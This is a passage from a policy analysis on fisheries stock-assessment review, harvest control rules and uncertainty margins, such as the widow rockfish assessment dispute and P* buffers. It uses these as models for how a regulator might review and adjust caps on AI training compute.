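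The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Terms of Reference for the Groundfish Stock Assessment Review Process for 2027-2028* (2026), a September draft, limits what analysts may change in an update to a US west coast assessment. They may extend the existing data series, correct errors in them and use a newer version of the same software. They may not substantially change the data sources, the population equations, the fitting method or the way they derive reference points. A subcommittee of the council's scientific committee reviews the assessment, mainly to decide whether it qualifies as an update and whether managers can use the results. A catch-only projection takes even less work, because analysts only replace forecast catches with actual ones and run the old model forward.

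ICES, the body that advises European governments, makes a similar distinction. Its benchmark workshops, which include outside reviewers, decide which data and method to use for a stock. ICES records these decisions in a stock annex, which its working group follows until the next benchmark.

### How a review panel works

A Pacific Council benchmark assessment starts with a workshop, held between January and April of an odd-numbered year, where the assessment team goes through the data with fishers, managers and reviewers. The team receives its final data at least twelve weeks before the review and submits a complete draft three weeks before.

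The panel has four members. The scientific committee appoints the chair from among its own members. At least one of the other reviewers comes from the Center for Independent Experts, a programme that the federal fisheries agency funds and an outside contractor runs. The contractor chooses the experts, so the agency can't pick a sympathetic reviewer, and each expert writes a separate report. Panel members may not have a financial interest in the subject or have worked on the assessment. Representatives of the fishing industry and the council's management team attend as advisers, and anyone may watch and comment.

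The panel normally meets for four or five days and ideally reviews two models. Its main power is to ask for more model runs. A reviewer who doubts the natural mortality rate, for example, can request a run with a lower rate and see how far the limit moves. Each request must be in writing and give a reason, and the team tries to answer before the meeting ends. The panel can't write its own assessment, force a rival model on the team or insist on a method when the dispute is a matter of professional opinion.

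By the end of the review, the panel and the team should agree on a base model and two alternatives, one with a smaller stock and one with a larger. The base model gets a probability of 50% and each alternative gets 25%. One accepted method puts the alternatives 1.15 standard deviations either side of the base estimate on a log scale. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and a base estimate of 80,000 tonnes, they would be about 45,000 and 142,000 tonnes. Managers can then see what a proposed catch would do to the stock in each case.

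The panel can exclude runs it considers flawed, send the assessment to a supplemental review later in the year, or reject it. Its report then goes to the scientific committee, which checks that everyone followed the rules and settles disputes between the panel and the team. Committee members who served on the panel or the team must recuse themselves. The committee isn't supposed to repeat the technical review, and should change the assessment only in exceptional circumstances, such as when it finds an error. The committee then recommends the overfishing limit (OFL) and sigma to the council.

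### Widow rockfish

Widow rockfish last had a benchmark assessment in 2015. Scientists updated that model in 2019, and the Pacific Fishery Management Council (2023) records a catch-only projection from 2023 in *Scientific and Statistical Committee's Groundfish Subcommittee Report on 2023 Stock Assessments*. A team presented another update in August 2025. *Stock assessment update for widow rockfish* (Kinneen, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) reported that earlier assessments had wrongly combined measurements of fish that hook-and-line boats threw back with those from other inshore fleets. Correcting the hook-and-line data changed the results greatly, even though those boats had taken less than 0.1% of the catch since 2014.

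Taylor and Gertseva explain why in *Responses to requests from the PFMC SSC*. The hook-and-line data included only tens of discarded fish and about a thousand landed ones, but the model gave both groups the same statistical weight. Most of the discarded fish were small, which raised the model's estimate of the number of young fish, so the 2019 update estimated that more young fish joined the stock in 2013 than in any other year of the fishery.

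The rules for updates allowed the team to correct this error. The subcommittee wanted further checks, however, and the team responded with a new model that went well beyond those rules. Taylor, Gertseva and colleagues (2025), in *Proposed new widow rockfish base model and changes from August 2025*, give the provisional effect of each step on the 2027 OFL:

| Model after each successive change | OFL for 2027 (tonnes) |
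|---|---|
| August 2025 update | 4,533 |
| New catch history for Washington State | 4,534 |
| Fewer fleets, with discards counted as catch | 3,445 |
| Data weights recalculated by the old method | 3,504 |
| Data weights calculated by a newer method | 5,632 |
| More eggs from larger fish | 5,075 |
| Final technical adjustments | 5,129 |

The newer weighting method alone raised the OFL by 61%, without any new data. It gave more weight to age data from landed fish and less to age data from the survey. This raised the estimated natural mortality of females from 0.119 to 0.135, which implied a more productive stock.

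In later runs, Taylor and Gertseva fixed natural mortality at 0.1, the standard value for a fish that lives to 54. This lowered the OFL to 1,307 tonnes and the estimated stock size from 50% to 22% of its unfished level, below the 25% at which managers would treat the stock as overfished. That result is probably too pessimistic, because the model kept estimating higher natural mortality when they did not fix the value. The retrospective test showed little sign of this sensitivity, with a Mohn's rho of only −0.04 for the proposed model.

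The supplemental review was in October 2025, during a federal government shutdown, so the assessment team and several committee members, who were federal employees, couldn't attend. The reviewers had the team's written answers but could not work out why so little hook-and-line data had such a large effect. In November the Pacific Fishery Management Council (2025) postponed adoption and asked for a second review in January. At that point, widow was the Council's only stock without default limits for 2027 and 2028.

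The Pacific Fishery Management Council (2026) adopted the assessment in March, but the overfishing limit (OFL) was still undecided. The default rule gave an OFL of 4,916 tonnes for 2027. The scientific committee used the same model but recommended 6,239 tonnes, 27% more, because the analysts had fixed steepness in advance. Steepness determines how well a depleted stock can reproduce. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on 2027-28 Harvest Specifications, Management Measures* (2026) explains that fixing it makes the model's estimate of Bmsy, the stock size that produces the maximum sustainable yield, unreliable. The committee instead used 40% of the unfished stock and based the OFL on the catch that the stock would yield at that level.

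Steepness had been fixed since the 2015 benchmark, and that choice could not be revisited in an update. According to a Pacific Fishery Management Council (2015) review, the committee's guidance on choosing steepness values may have been inconsistent.

In June 2026 the council set the catch limit at 6,238 tonnes for each of the two years. It had hoped for a widow benchmark in 2027, but its final plan for that year includes just a catch-only projection. The next benchmark could come in 2029, fourteen years after the last.

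### The 2026 evaluation

During the widow dispute, consultants were evaluating the whole review process for the council. *Evaluation of the Pacific Fishery Management Council Stock Assessment Review Process* (Remington, Kilarski and colleagues, 2026) drew on official documents, council meetings and conversations with nearly 40 people. Most were scientists, managers, council staff or members of advisory bodies, and one focus group had only one participant, from a non-governmental organisation.

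The consultants found that participants regard the process as rigorous and transparent. This is stronger evidence of a good reputation than of accurate assessments, because the consultants studied perceptions, which they acknowledge may not match reality. Their findings on workload are more direct, since the participants do the work. Staff shortages and the cost of peer review limit the number of assessments, and later meetings often reopen questions that a panel has already settled. Long gaps between benchmarks produce large changes in catch advice that fishers find hard to understand.

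Some council members told the consultants that they felt compelled to revisit scientific questions, while the scientific committee felt pressure to consider management trade-offs. Both could have happened with the widow limit. In November 2025 the council asked for projections that began with a catch of 8,842 tonnes, nearly twice the limit that the default rule later produced. It also asked staff to explore with the committee how much discretion there was to recommend a different catch. The committee's higher OFL followed in April. The committee's scientific reasons are respectable and follow new federal guidance, and there is no direct evidence that pressure changed the number. But the committee departed from the default rule for one stock, after the model review ended, and called for a workshop before anyone does so again.

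The first version of the evaluation listed five inaccurate or non-existent references, which damaged the consultants' credibility. They had used ChatGPT to compile the bibliography and had not checked it properly. They had also presented some paraphrases as quotations. They corrected the references and quotations in May 2026.

The Pacific Fishery Management Council (2026) responded in June by extending the data workshops to updates, adding another industry representative to the panel process and asking for a plan to show fishers the results before each panel meets. It also told staff to study when an assessment should stop and how to set a limit if the scientific committee can't endorse one. The changes should reduce surprises, but the extra workshops will add to the workload that participants complained about.

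### How often to reopen a model

The widow rockfish assessments show the harm in waiting to correct an error. The mistake in the hook-and-line data persisted from one assessment to the next because analysts carried over the old treatment. Correcting it in the 2019 model still gave a 2027 OFL of 8,290 tonnes, so the error explains only part of the drop to 4,916 tonnes. Newer age data and changes in method account for most of the rest.

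Frequent reopening also has a drawback. *SSC DRP Workshop Key Stocks* lists the maximum sustainable yield of Atlantic herring from four successive assessments, the last a 2018 benchmark. The estimates were 178,374 tonnes, then 53,000, 77,247 and 112,000. A fleet that had bought boats based on the first figure would have been in trouble by the second, and some of the resulting cuts might have proved unnecessary by the fourth. Some of the movement must reflect real changes in the stock, but assessments can disagree widely even about the same year.

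Reviewers can look for errors without immediately moving the limit. In 2025, for example, the outside reviewers of the Bering Sea pollock model asked for a test run that included the Russian catch. If both fleets fish a single stock, the model has in some years left out 17% to 31% of their combined catch. A test run lets managers see how much the omission matters before they decide whether to change the assessment. Under the Pacific Council's rules for updates, a new data source like this would normally have to wait for a benchmark assessment.

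An older approved model can also cover a short delay. The 2025 shutdown kept analysts from finishing some Alaskan groundfish assessments, and National Fisherman's *NMFMC sets 2026-27 groundfish TACs for Alaska waters* reports that the scientific committee there relied on the reviewed 2024 assessments. An older model was a weaker option for widow rockfish, because everyone knew by then that the 2019 update contained an error.

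In practice, capacity often determines which type of assessment a stock gets. The Pacific Council's plan for 2027 has benchmark assessments for three species, update assessments for two, and catch-only projections for seven stocks.

### A benchmark for effective compute

Suppose a regulator estimates the efficiency multiplier, A, by testing new AI models against models from a reference date. In an update assessment, the regulator would add the latest models and repeat the calculation. In a benchmark assessment, reviewers would reconsider the choice of tests and how companies count FLOP, including the compute for reinforcement learning. They would also examine whether the method should track the best models or the model trained with the least compute at each level of capability, and whether compute savings in small experiments hold for runs near the cap.

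These choices could move a cap much further than they moved the widow limit. Replacing a method that estimates a 3-fold first-year gain with one that estimates a 16-fold gain would cut the cap by 81%. A panel should therefore publish a table like the one for widow, showing the cap after each change, so developers and the public can see which decision moved it.

Finding reviewers would be difficult. The Pacific Council's rule on financial interests would exclude employees of AI companies and anyone who owns their shares. Its rule against reviewing one's own work would also exclude many independent experts, such as Ho and his co-authors, who could not review a method built on their own formula. The panel could still draw on academics, government institutes and former company researchers who have sold their shares. Company engineers would attend as advisers, as fishers do, and the law should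 require them to answer questions. The October widow review went badly because the people who understood the model were absent.

Reviewers would also need to see confidential training records. Outside evaluators already work inside Anthropic, which shows that a company can allow such access, but a voluntary arrangement gives the company too much control for this purpose. A regulator's panel should be able to inspect any record used in the estimate, even one it can't publish.

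The fisheries timetable is far too slow for AI training caps. The widow review took seven months, from August 2025 to March 2026. If the sigma for one year's efficiency gain is 1.2, as estimated earlier, a forecast of A that is off by one standard deviation would be wrong by a factor of 2 after seven months. Updating every three months would reduce that to about 1.35. But a faulty method will give a faulty answer at every update, so updates alone aren't enough.

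An annual benchmark seems a reasonable minimum. In the earlier example of a regulator who assumes a 3-fold yearly gain when the true gain is 6-fold, correcting the method would halve the cap after one year but cut it to an eighth after three. More frequent benchmarks would usually make the corrections to a training cap smaller, although they may unsettle a fishery. The regulator should also hold an extra benchmark when a new kind of training appears, such as the kind used for the first reasoning models. The workload should be manageable, since the Pacific Council held three panels in 2023 and a training cap would need only one or two a year.

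## Writing the rule that turns an estimate into a limit

After reviewers accept an estimate of a stock, managers have to turn it into a catch limit. If they decide how to do this anew each time, a low estimate leads to an argument about how much income the fleet should lose. Many fisheries bodies therefore adopt a harvest control rule, a formula agreed in advance that sets the limit from the estimate. Managers can agree more easily on how to respond to a low estimate before anyone knows whether the next one will be low.

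Kvamsdal, Eide and colleagues, in *Harvest control rules in modern fisheries management* (2016), compare managers who commit to a rule in advance to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. They think rules have probably made unpopular catch cuts easier to defend. A 1995 United Nations agreement pushed countries towards rules by requiring them to set reference points for the stocks it covers. Most formulas in use are simple ones that experts considered sensible, so there is good reason to test them against alternatives.

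### Three basic shapes

Let B be the latest estimate of biomass, h the target harvest rate and T a trigger, the biomass below which managers fish less intensively. The three common shapes are:

- Constant catch: limit = a fixed number of tonnes.
- Constant harvest rate: limit = h × B.
- Sloping rate: limit = h × B if B is at or above T, and h × (B/T) × B if it is below.

A constant catch gives the fleet a steady income and needs no new estimates, but it takes a larger share of the stock as the stock shrinks. The hypothetical stock introduced earlier can sustain a catch of 20,000 tonnes at a biomass of 100,000 tonnes. If a few bad years reduce it to 80,000 tonnes, its yearly surplus falls to 19,200 tonnes, and the same catch shrinks it further. Simulations of North Sea cod in *Robust fisheries management strategies under deep uncertainty* support the general point that a constant harvest rate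 responds better to changes in stock size. But no constant rate met the sustainability targets throughout those simulations either, because the climate kept changing.

The sloping rule goes further and takes a smaller share of a small stock, which leaves more fish to breed. Suppose the target rate is 20%, the trigger is 100,000 tonnes and the estimate is 60,000. The rate is 20% × 60,000/100,000, or 12%, and the limit is 7,200 tonnes. Now suppose that the true biomass is 45,000 tonnes:

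| | Constant rate | Sloping rate |
|---|---|---|
| Limit from the estimate of 60,000 tonnes | 12,000 | 7,200 |
| Limit if managers had known the true biomass | 9,000 | 4,050 |
| Share of the true stock that the fleet takes | 27% | 16% |
| Share the formula gives for the true biomass | 20% | 9% |

The estimate is a third too high, which makes the limit a third too high under the constant rate and 78% too high under the sloping rule. The error is larger under the sloping rule because its formula uses the estimate twice, once to set the rate and once to turn the rate into tonnes. When the stock is well below the trigger, the error in the limit is twice the error in the estimate on a log scale, so a sigma of 0.36 for biomass becomes 0.72 for the limit.

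The sloping rule is still safer in this example, since the fleet takes 16% of the stock instead of 27%. But it also makes limits less predictable. If the estimate falls by 10%, a constant rate cuts the limit by 10%, while the sloping rule cuts it by 19%, even if the fall was only noise in the survey.

### The 40-10 rule and the ICES rule

The Pacific Council's 40-10 rule for groundfish starts to reduce the catch when a stock falls below 40% of its unfished size and stops fishing at 10%. Between those points the catch lies on a straight line:

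limit = h × 0.4K × (B − 0.1K) / (0.3K),

where K is the unfished biomass. For the invented stock, with K at 200,000 tonnes and h at 20%, the limit is 16,000 tonnes at a biomass of 80,000, then 8,000 at 50,000 and zero at 20,000. Managers rarely use the lowest part of the line, because a stock below 25% normally gets a separate rebuilding plan. The United States and Canada also made a 40-10 adjustment part of their default policy for Pacific whiting, according to National Marine Fisheries Service's *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; Fisheries Off West Coast States; Pacific Coast Groundfish Fishery*, the rule that set the 2015 catch.

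The same percentage error in biomass causes a larger percentage error in the limit as the stock approaches the closing point. If the true biomass is 30,000 tonnes and the estimate is 40,000, again a third too high, the limit doubles from 2,667 tonnes to 5,333. But the 40-10 rule depends on the stock's size relative to K, which the same assessment estimates. If the assessment overestimates both by a third, the relative size is correct and the limit is only a third too high.

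ICES uses a trigger in tonnes. Its rule for long-lived stocks with full assessments, as ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) sets it out, is:

- F = Fmsy if the spawning biomass is at or above the trigger.
- F = Fmsy × (spawning biomass / trigger) if it is below.

F is the fishing pressure. Blim is a limit lower than the trigger, and a stock below it is at high risk of producing too few young. If the second formula wouldn't bring the stock back above Blim in the short term, ICES advises a catch that would, or zero if no catch would. In June 2025, ICES (2025) published zero-catch advice in the Celtic Seas after three straight years with few or no young fish.

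The trigger is lower than its name might suggest. ICES defines it as the fifth percentile of the biomass when fishing is at Fmsy, so a well-managed stock should fall below it by chance about one year in twenty. ICES avoids Bmsy because estimates of it depend heavily on conditions staying as they were.

Short-lived species need a different rule because most of the catch comes from fish born very recently. For some of these stocks, ICES sets the amount that must stay in the sea to spawn and advises catching the rest, up to a maximum fishing pressure. If 50,000 tonnes must remain, an estimate of 60,000 tonnes allows a catch of 10,000, even if the true biomass is 45,000 and nothing should be caught. The maximum matters because scientists estimate large stocks less precisely.

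### Four rules for New England cod and haddock

In *Evaluation of Alternative Harvest Control Rules for New England Groundfish*, a 2021 paper for the Gulf of Maine Research Institute, Mazur, Cadrin and colleagues simulated four harvest control rules. They ran each version of the simulation 1,000 times, covering the years 2019 to 2040, with a new stock assessment every two years in most versions. The main test case was Gulf of Maine cod, which was overfished at the start of the simulation.

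The ramp set fishing pressure at 75% of Fmsy and reduced it steadily once spawning biomass fell below half of its target. The P* rule set the catch from an accepted probability of overfishing, and it also became stricter when the stock was small. The step made one small cut, from 75% to 70% of Fmsy, which lasted until the stock had recovered. The constrained ramp worked like the ramp but limited changes in the catch to 20% a year.

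Mazur and colleagues first gave the simulated managers a correct assessment model. They then doubled the true natural mortality without updating the model, and in another version they also let warming water reduce the number of young fish.

| Rule | Years to rebuild cod, correct model | Overfishing starts, mortality wrong | Overfishing starts, mortality and young fish wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 9 | Year 8 | After 6 years |
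| P* | 9 | Year 6 | After 6 years |
| Step | 10 | Within 5 years | At once |
| Constrained ramp | 9 | Year 15 | After 12 years |

With a correct model, even the step rebuilt the stock only a year later than the others, and it gave the fleet larger and steadier catches in the early years. When the model assumed the wrong mortality, no rule kept the cod rebuilt for more than two years. The ramp reduces fishing only when the assessment shows a small stock, and this assessment overestimated the stock for years. Fishing and biomass then cycled under the ramp and the P* rule.

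The constrained ramp delayed overfishing the longest, largely because its catches could not rise quickly when the stock seemed to recover. The evidence on the step is less clear. Mazur and colleagues say in their discussion that it led to less long-term overfishing than the ramp when both assumptions were wrong, but in their results they report overfishing under the step throughout that simulation.

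For Georges Bank haddock, which started well above its target, the ramp, the P* rule and the step gave similar results because the stock rarely fell far enough for them to differ. When the survey gradually missed more haddock than the model assumed, the assessment underestimated the stock and every rule set more cautious limits. Mazur and colleagues concluded that the type of assessment error affected the long-term state of a stock more than the choice of rule did. Their comparison of the ramp and the P* rule is weak, though, because they used the same uncertainty in every P* calculation, which made the two rules behave almost identically.

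Triggers performed better in other simulations. *An Evaluation of a Harvest Control Rule* (Kell, De Bruyn and Mosqueira, 2012) tested Atlantic yellowfin tuna with an assessment that set natural mortality 25% too high. The stock collapsed under a constant fishing rate but stabilised under a rule that reduced fishing when biomass fell below 75% of Bmsy. The paper concluded that good management is "more important than stock assessment", which is too strong for what it called a preliminary example. In the cod simulation, the error was much larger and the slope didn't prevent overfishing. A trigger can make up for a moderate error as long as the assessment still detects the decline.

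### Triggers against buffers

A regulator who distrusts an estimate can either reduce fishing when the stock looks small or lower every limit by a safety margin. In *Implementing the precautionary approach into fisheries management* (2022), Mildenberger, Berg and colleagues compared these approaches by testing more than 80 rules on three depleted stocks with different life histories: fast-growing anchovy, haddock, and slow-growing Greenland halibut. They used each rule to set limits over 35 simulated years, based on estimates from a model much like the one-equation model described earlier.

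In the next table, the "best estimate" rule targets Fmsy with no safeguard. The buffer rule sets the limit at the 25th percentile of the model's range of possible catches, instead of the middle. The trigger rule uses the middle but reduces fishing in proportion once biomass falls below Bmsy. Risk is the chance that biomass is below half of Bmsy.

| Stock | Rule | Relative catch | Risk | Yearly variation in catch |
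|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchovy | Best estimate | 0.80 | 32% | 64% |
| | Buffer | 0.74 | 16% | 49% |
| | Trigger | 0.88 | 18% | 69% |
| Haddock | Best estimate | 0.99 | 18% | 30% |
| | Buffer | 0.91 | 13% | 27% |
| | Trigger | 0.96 | 8% | 42% |
| Greenland halibut | Best estimate | 1.04 | 10% | 12% |
| | Buffer | 0.96 | 6% | 11% |
| | Trigger | 1.00 | 4% | 13% |

For haddock and halibut, the trigger reduced risk more than the buffer did and gave up less catch. For anchovy, the buffer was slightly safer, but the trigger produced 19% more fish. The buffer gave steadier catches for all three stocks, as expected from the arithmetic of the sloping rule.

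In the study's detailed results, a trigger at half of Bmsy reduced the risk for all three stocks and slightly increased the catch, compared with having no safeguard, probably because depleted stocks recovered sooner and then yielded more. This rule is an exception to the trade-off described in the study's summary, in which both approaches lower risk but also reduce catch.

Stricter triggers soon added little protection. Raising the haddock trigger from Bmsy to four times Bmsy cut the catch by 43% but lowered the risk only from 8% to 7%. A rule that closed the haddock fishery whenever the estimate fell below Bmsy also performed poorly. It cut the catch by about a quarter compared with the ordinary trigger at Bmsy. Yearly variation rose to 88% because small changes in the estimate could open or close the whole fishery.

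### When managers override the formula

A formula responds only to the quantities it includes. Kvamsdal and colleagues examined six fisheries or groups of fisheries and found only one rule, for Pacific sardine, that explicitly used environmental conditions. Many rules also ignore how uncertain the estimate is. *Bayesian stock assessment of Pacific herring in Prince William Sound, Alaska* criticizes one such rule, which compares a single forecast with fixed thresholds. Under that rule, a forecast of 60,000 tonnes leads to the same harvest rate whether the likely error is 5,000 tonnes or 30,000.

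Rules for single stocks can conflict when boats catch several species together. If the limit for cod is very low and the limit for haddock is high, the fleet must either exceed the cod limit or leave much of the haddock uncaught. The two formulas don't determine which, so someone has to decide. Reference points also go out of date, and ICES considers its own valid for only about five to ten years.

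Managers sometimes depart from their rules. For 2025 and 2026, the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Groundfish Harvest Specifications and Management Measures for 2025-26* applied the default rules to every stock except Dover sole, rex sole, California quillback rockfish and shortspine thornyhead. The council's *Draft Harvest Specifications Section of the Pacific Coast Groundfish Fishery* (2024) explains that the default for rex sole accepted a 40% chance that the limit was too high. The council chose 45% instead. This departure was small, and it was made openly, since the council adopts such changes at public meetings and the federal agency then invites comments before they become law, according to the National Marine Fisheries Service and Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Joint Report on Harvest Specifications Flexibilities and Adaptive Management* (2025).

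In New England, discretion seems to have worked less well. Under the region's rule, managers are supposed to use a lower fishing rate for stocks that need rebuilding, but Mazur and colleagues report that the rate has not been consistent in practice. In 2019 the council sent some catch recommendations back to its scientific committee. Kvamsdal and colleagues warn more generally that special provisions let short-term pressure back in, and all six of their cases had provisions that weakened the link between the indicator and the limit. Managers have also rewritten whole rules in a crisis, when a commitment made in advance should matter most.

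*Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives* compared groundfish stocks along the west coast of North America. In the US regions, fishing aimed at a stock stops automatically if its estimated biomass falls below a lower limit, while managers and the minister in British Columbia have more discretion. Stocks whose rules included a lower limit stayed closer to their targets and were less likely to be fished too hard. Such limits are more common in the United States, so the comparison can't separate their effect from other regional differences.

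For some EU stocks, ICES publishes a range of fishing pressures around Fmsy. Any value in the range should give at least 95% of the maximum long-term catch, and ICES caps the upper end to keep the yearly chance of the stock falling below Blim at 5% or less. This is a workable compromise because ministers can consider mixed catches or jobs when they choose a value, without changing the rule.

### How the MIRI draft changes its thresholds

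The MIRI draft lets its technical agency, the Coalition Technical Body, propose new FLOP thresholds. If waiting would create a security risk, the agency's head can change a threshold at once, but the change lasts only thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto.

Scher and colleagues expect the agency to learn about algorithmic progress by monitoring runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and to adjust the thresholds accordingly. The articles that set and change the thresholds do not state how much progress should prompt a change, how large the change should be, or when the agency must review the thresholds. They also set no default for cases where evidence is missing.

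This leaves the two governments to negotiate every lasting reduction. If they can't agree, an emergency cut expires and the cap goes back to 10^24 FLOP. A fixed cap allows more effective compute every year, so either government could loosen the limit by refusing to act. If the treaty contained a formula, a veto would block departures from the formula, and the cap would keep falling without a new agreement.

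### A control rule for a training cap

The simplest formula, cap = L/A, works like a constant harvest rate, with 1/A as the counterpart of biomass. Adding a slope that lowers the rate as 1/A falls would make little sense. Fishery managers lower the harvest rate so that the stock can recover, but efficient training methods don't disappear when developers train less.

A slope is more useful as protection against setting L, the limit on effective compute, too high. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before developers train it. A regulator can still test finished models. If models trained within the cap start to do well on tests of dangerous capabilities, L was probably too generous and the rule should lower it. The sketch below does this with an invented score, S, from 0 to 100:

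| Part of the rule | ICES, long-lived stocks | Training cap |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Forecast of spawning biomass for the year of the limit | Forecast of A for the last day of the quarter; S, the best score of any model trained within the cap |
| Trigger | A fixed biomass in tonnes | S = 60 |
| Response | Fmsy above the trigger, a proportional reduction below it, and zero if the stock cannot recover above Blim | L/A up to S = 60; (L/A) × (80 − S)/20 from 60 to 80; no new training from 80 |
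| Timetable | For example, data to the end of 2019, assessment in 2020, limit for 2021 | Data to 31 March, estimate by 31 May, cap for July to September, then repeat each quarter |
| If no estimate arrives | Simpler methods for stocks without a full assessment | The cap falls by 44% from the previous quarter |

Suppose L is 10^24 FLOP, A is 3 on 31 March and triples each year, and the best score is 65. By 30 September, A should be about 5.2. The slope multiplies L/A by (80 − 65)/20, or 0.75, so the cap is about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the March value of A without a forecast would make the cap 1.7 times as high. The fisheries timetable in the table would be much worse, because its data are a year old when the limit takes effect and two years old when the limit expires.

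The slope has the same weakness as in a fishery. If A is a third higher than forecast and the best model would score 70 on a better test, the formula should have given about 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, half of the actual cap. Even so, a model trained at the actual cap would have 10^24 FLOP of effective compute, less than the 1.3 × 10^24 it would have under L/A alone. The slope would not help if a single model jumped from below 60 to above 80, because the regulator would learn of the danger only after the training run.

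A reduction of 44% a quarter corresponds to 10-fold progress a year. That is somewhat faster than the 7.6-fold average of the published estimates used earlier, so companies would usually gain nothing by withholding data. The regulator could choose a lower cap than the formula gives and publish its reasons, but a higher cap should require every council member's approval.

The rule needs to state from the start that each run follows the cap in force on the day it begins, since a quarterly change could otherwise make a lawful run illegal halfway through. It also needs to lower the monitoring threshold along with the cap, because under the present draft nobody inspects runs below 10^22 FLOP.

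## Sizing the safety margin for uncertainty

A limit set directly from the best estimate will be too high about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to be above the truth as below it. US fisheries councils therefore set the acceptable biological catch (ABC) below the overfishing limit (OFL). Several size the gap by choosing P*, the acceptable probability that the ABC exceeds the true OFL.

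*A probability-based approach to setting annual catch levels* (Shertzer, Prager and Williams, 2008) presents a method of this kind, designed to satisfy US law. The method projects a stock forward with random variation and allows for errors in the reference point and in how managers carry out the limit. The Pacific Council uses a simpler version from Ralston and colleagues, which needs only the best estimate and sigma.

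### From an accepted risk to a multiplier

Let T be the true OFL, which nobody knows, and X the estimate. Assume that

ln X = ln T + e,

where the error e follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation sigma. Managers multiply X by some number m below 1 to get the limit. The limit is too high if mX is greater than T, which happens when e is greater than −ln m. The normal curve is symmetrical, so this is as likely as e being less than ln m.

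Now let z be the standard normal quantile at P*, the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability P*. The chance of a limit that is too high equals P* when ln m = z × sigma, so

limit = best estimate × exp(z × sigma).

At a P* of 0.40, z is −0.253. With Ralston and colleagues' sigma of 0.36, the multiplier is exp(−0.091), or 0.913, which is a cut of 9%. At a P* of 0.5, z is zero and the limit equals the best estimate. The multipliers for the Pacific Council's three current values of sigma are:

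| Sigma | P* = 0.45 | P* = 0.40 | P* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

A P* of 0.45 lowers the limit only modestly, however poor the data. With a sigma of 2, the estimate has about a one-in-three chance of being wrong by a factor of more than seven, yet the limit falls by only 22%.

For the invented stock, the estimated OFL was 16,000 tonnes and the committee recommended 13,000. At a sigma of 0.5, that corresponds to a P* of 0.34. Better data later put the biomass at 50,000 tonnes, which makes the true OFL 10,000, so the recommended catch was still too high. The council would have needed a P* of about 0.17 to lower the catch to 10,000 tonnes.

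P* is also a yearly probability. If the fleet lands the whole ABC every year at a P* of 0.40, managers should expect overfishing in four years out of ten. Those years may come in a row, because an assessment that is too high one year is often too high the next.

### Larger margins for poorer data

Most councils sort their stocks into tiers by the quality of the data. The Pacific Council has three, which it calls categories, and sigma doubles from each to the next. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019) also gives the formula by which sigma grows as an assessment ages:

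sigma in year t = baseline sigma × (1 + 0.075 × (t − 1)).

For a stock in the best category, sigma rises from 0.5 in the first year to 0.84 in the tenth, and the cut at a P* of 0.45 rises from 6.1% to 10%. The formula does not apply to the poorest category, whose OFLs stay constant from year to year.

According to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026), P* can't exceed 0.45 and the default sigmas are lower limits. Its draft figures for 2027 show the effect on individual stocks. The last two columns match each cut to the committee's published table of reductions.

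| Stock | OFL (tonnes) | ABC (tonnes) | Cut | Sigma | P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sablefish | 14,935 | 13,964 | 6.5% | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Petrale sole | 2,645 | 2,449 | 7.4% | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| English sole | 4,072 | 3,168 | 22.2% | 2 | 0.45 |
| Arrowtooth flounder | 12,152 | 7,947 | 34.6% | 1.68 | 0.40 |
| Pacific cod | 3,200 | 1,926 | 39.8% | 2 | 0.40 |

Arrowtooth flounder has a smaller sigma than English sole but gets a larger cut, because its P* is 0.40 instead of 0.45. Lowering the accepted risk by five percentage points can therefore outweigh a difference in data quality.

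Tiers give the fleet a reason to support better data collection. If Pacific cod moved to the best category with the same OFL and P*, its ABC would rise from 1,926 tonnes to about 2,820.

The uncertainty buffer is often a small part of the total reduction. When the system began in 2011, the Pacific Council used a P* of 0.45 and a sigma of 0.36 for its best-assessed stocks, a cut of only 4%. In the limits that Ralston and colleagues list, other considerations brought Dover sole's final catch limit down to 56% of the OFL, but the 4% was the entire margin for ten stocks, including petrale sole and chilipepper rockfish.

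### Pacific sardine in 2026-27

Sigma can also reflect a missing assessment, as it did for Pacific sardine. Managers closed the main sardine fishery in the 2015-16 season, and boats now land small amounts, mostly as live bait. In 2025 scientists updated the assessment and estimated the stock at 30,158 tonnes of fish aged one year or more. A harvest rate of 17.7%, with 87% of the stock assumed to be in US waters, gave an OFL of 4,645 tonnes.

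The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on Pacific Sardine Assessment, Harvest Specifications* (2025) put the assessment in the middle category, partly because the survey had also caught Japanese sardine and nobody had tried to separate the two species in the biomass estimate. The council's *Pacific Sardine Harvest Specifications and Management Measures for 2025-2026* (2025) gives an acceptable biological catch of 3,957 tonnes at a P* of 0.45, which implies a sigma of about 1.28.

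Pacific sardine had no assessment in 2026 because the council had given priority to a review of the survey. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Pacific Sardine Specifications and Management Measures for 2026–27* (2026) carried over the overfishing limit (OFL) of 4,645 tonnes and raised sigma to 2.0. The scientific committee supported the increase because it had no new information and because sardine have a short generation time, so an old estimate soon describes fish that are no longer there. The acceptable biological catch (ABC) fell by 9% to 3,613 tonnes, entirely because the committee had less confidence in the same estimate. The ageing formula would have added only 0.075 to sigma for another year, so the increase to 2.0 was a judgement.

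The fishing industry's advisers noted in the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Supplemental Coastal Pelagic Species Advisory Subpanel Report on Pacific Sardine Harvest Specifications* (2026) that a newer acoustic and trawl survey had found 66,640 tonnes, more than twice the carried-over figure. The committee couldn't use that figure because the survey gave no separate total for fish aged one or more. The advisers asked for a way to produce that total, which seems a better remedy than a larger sigma.

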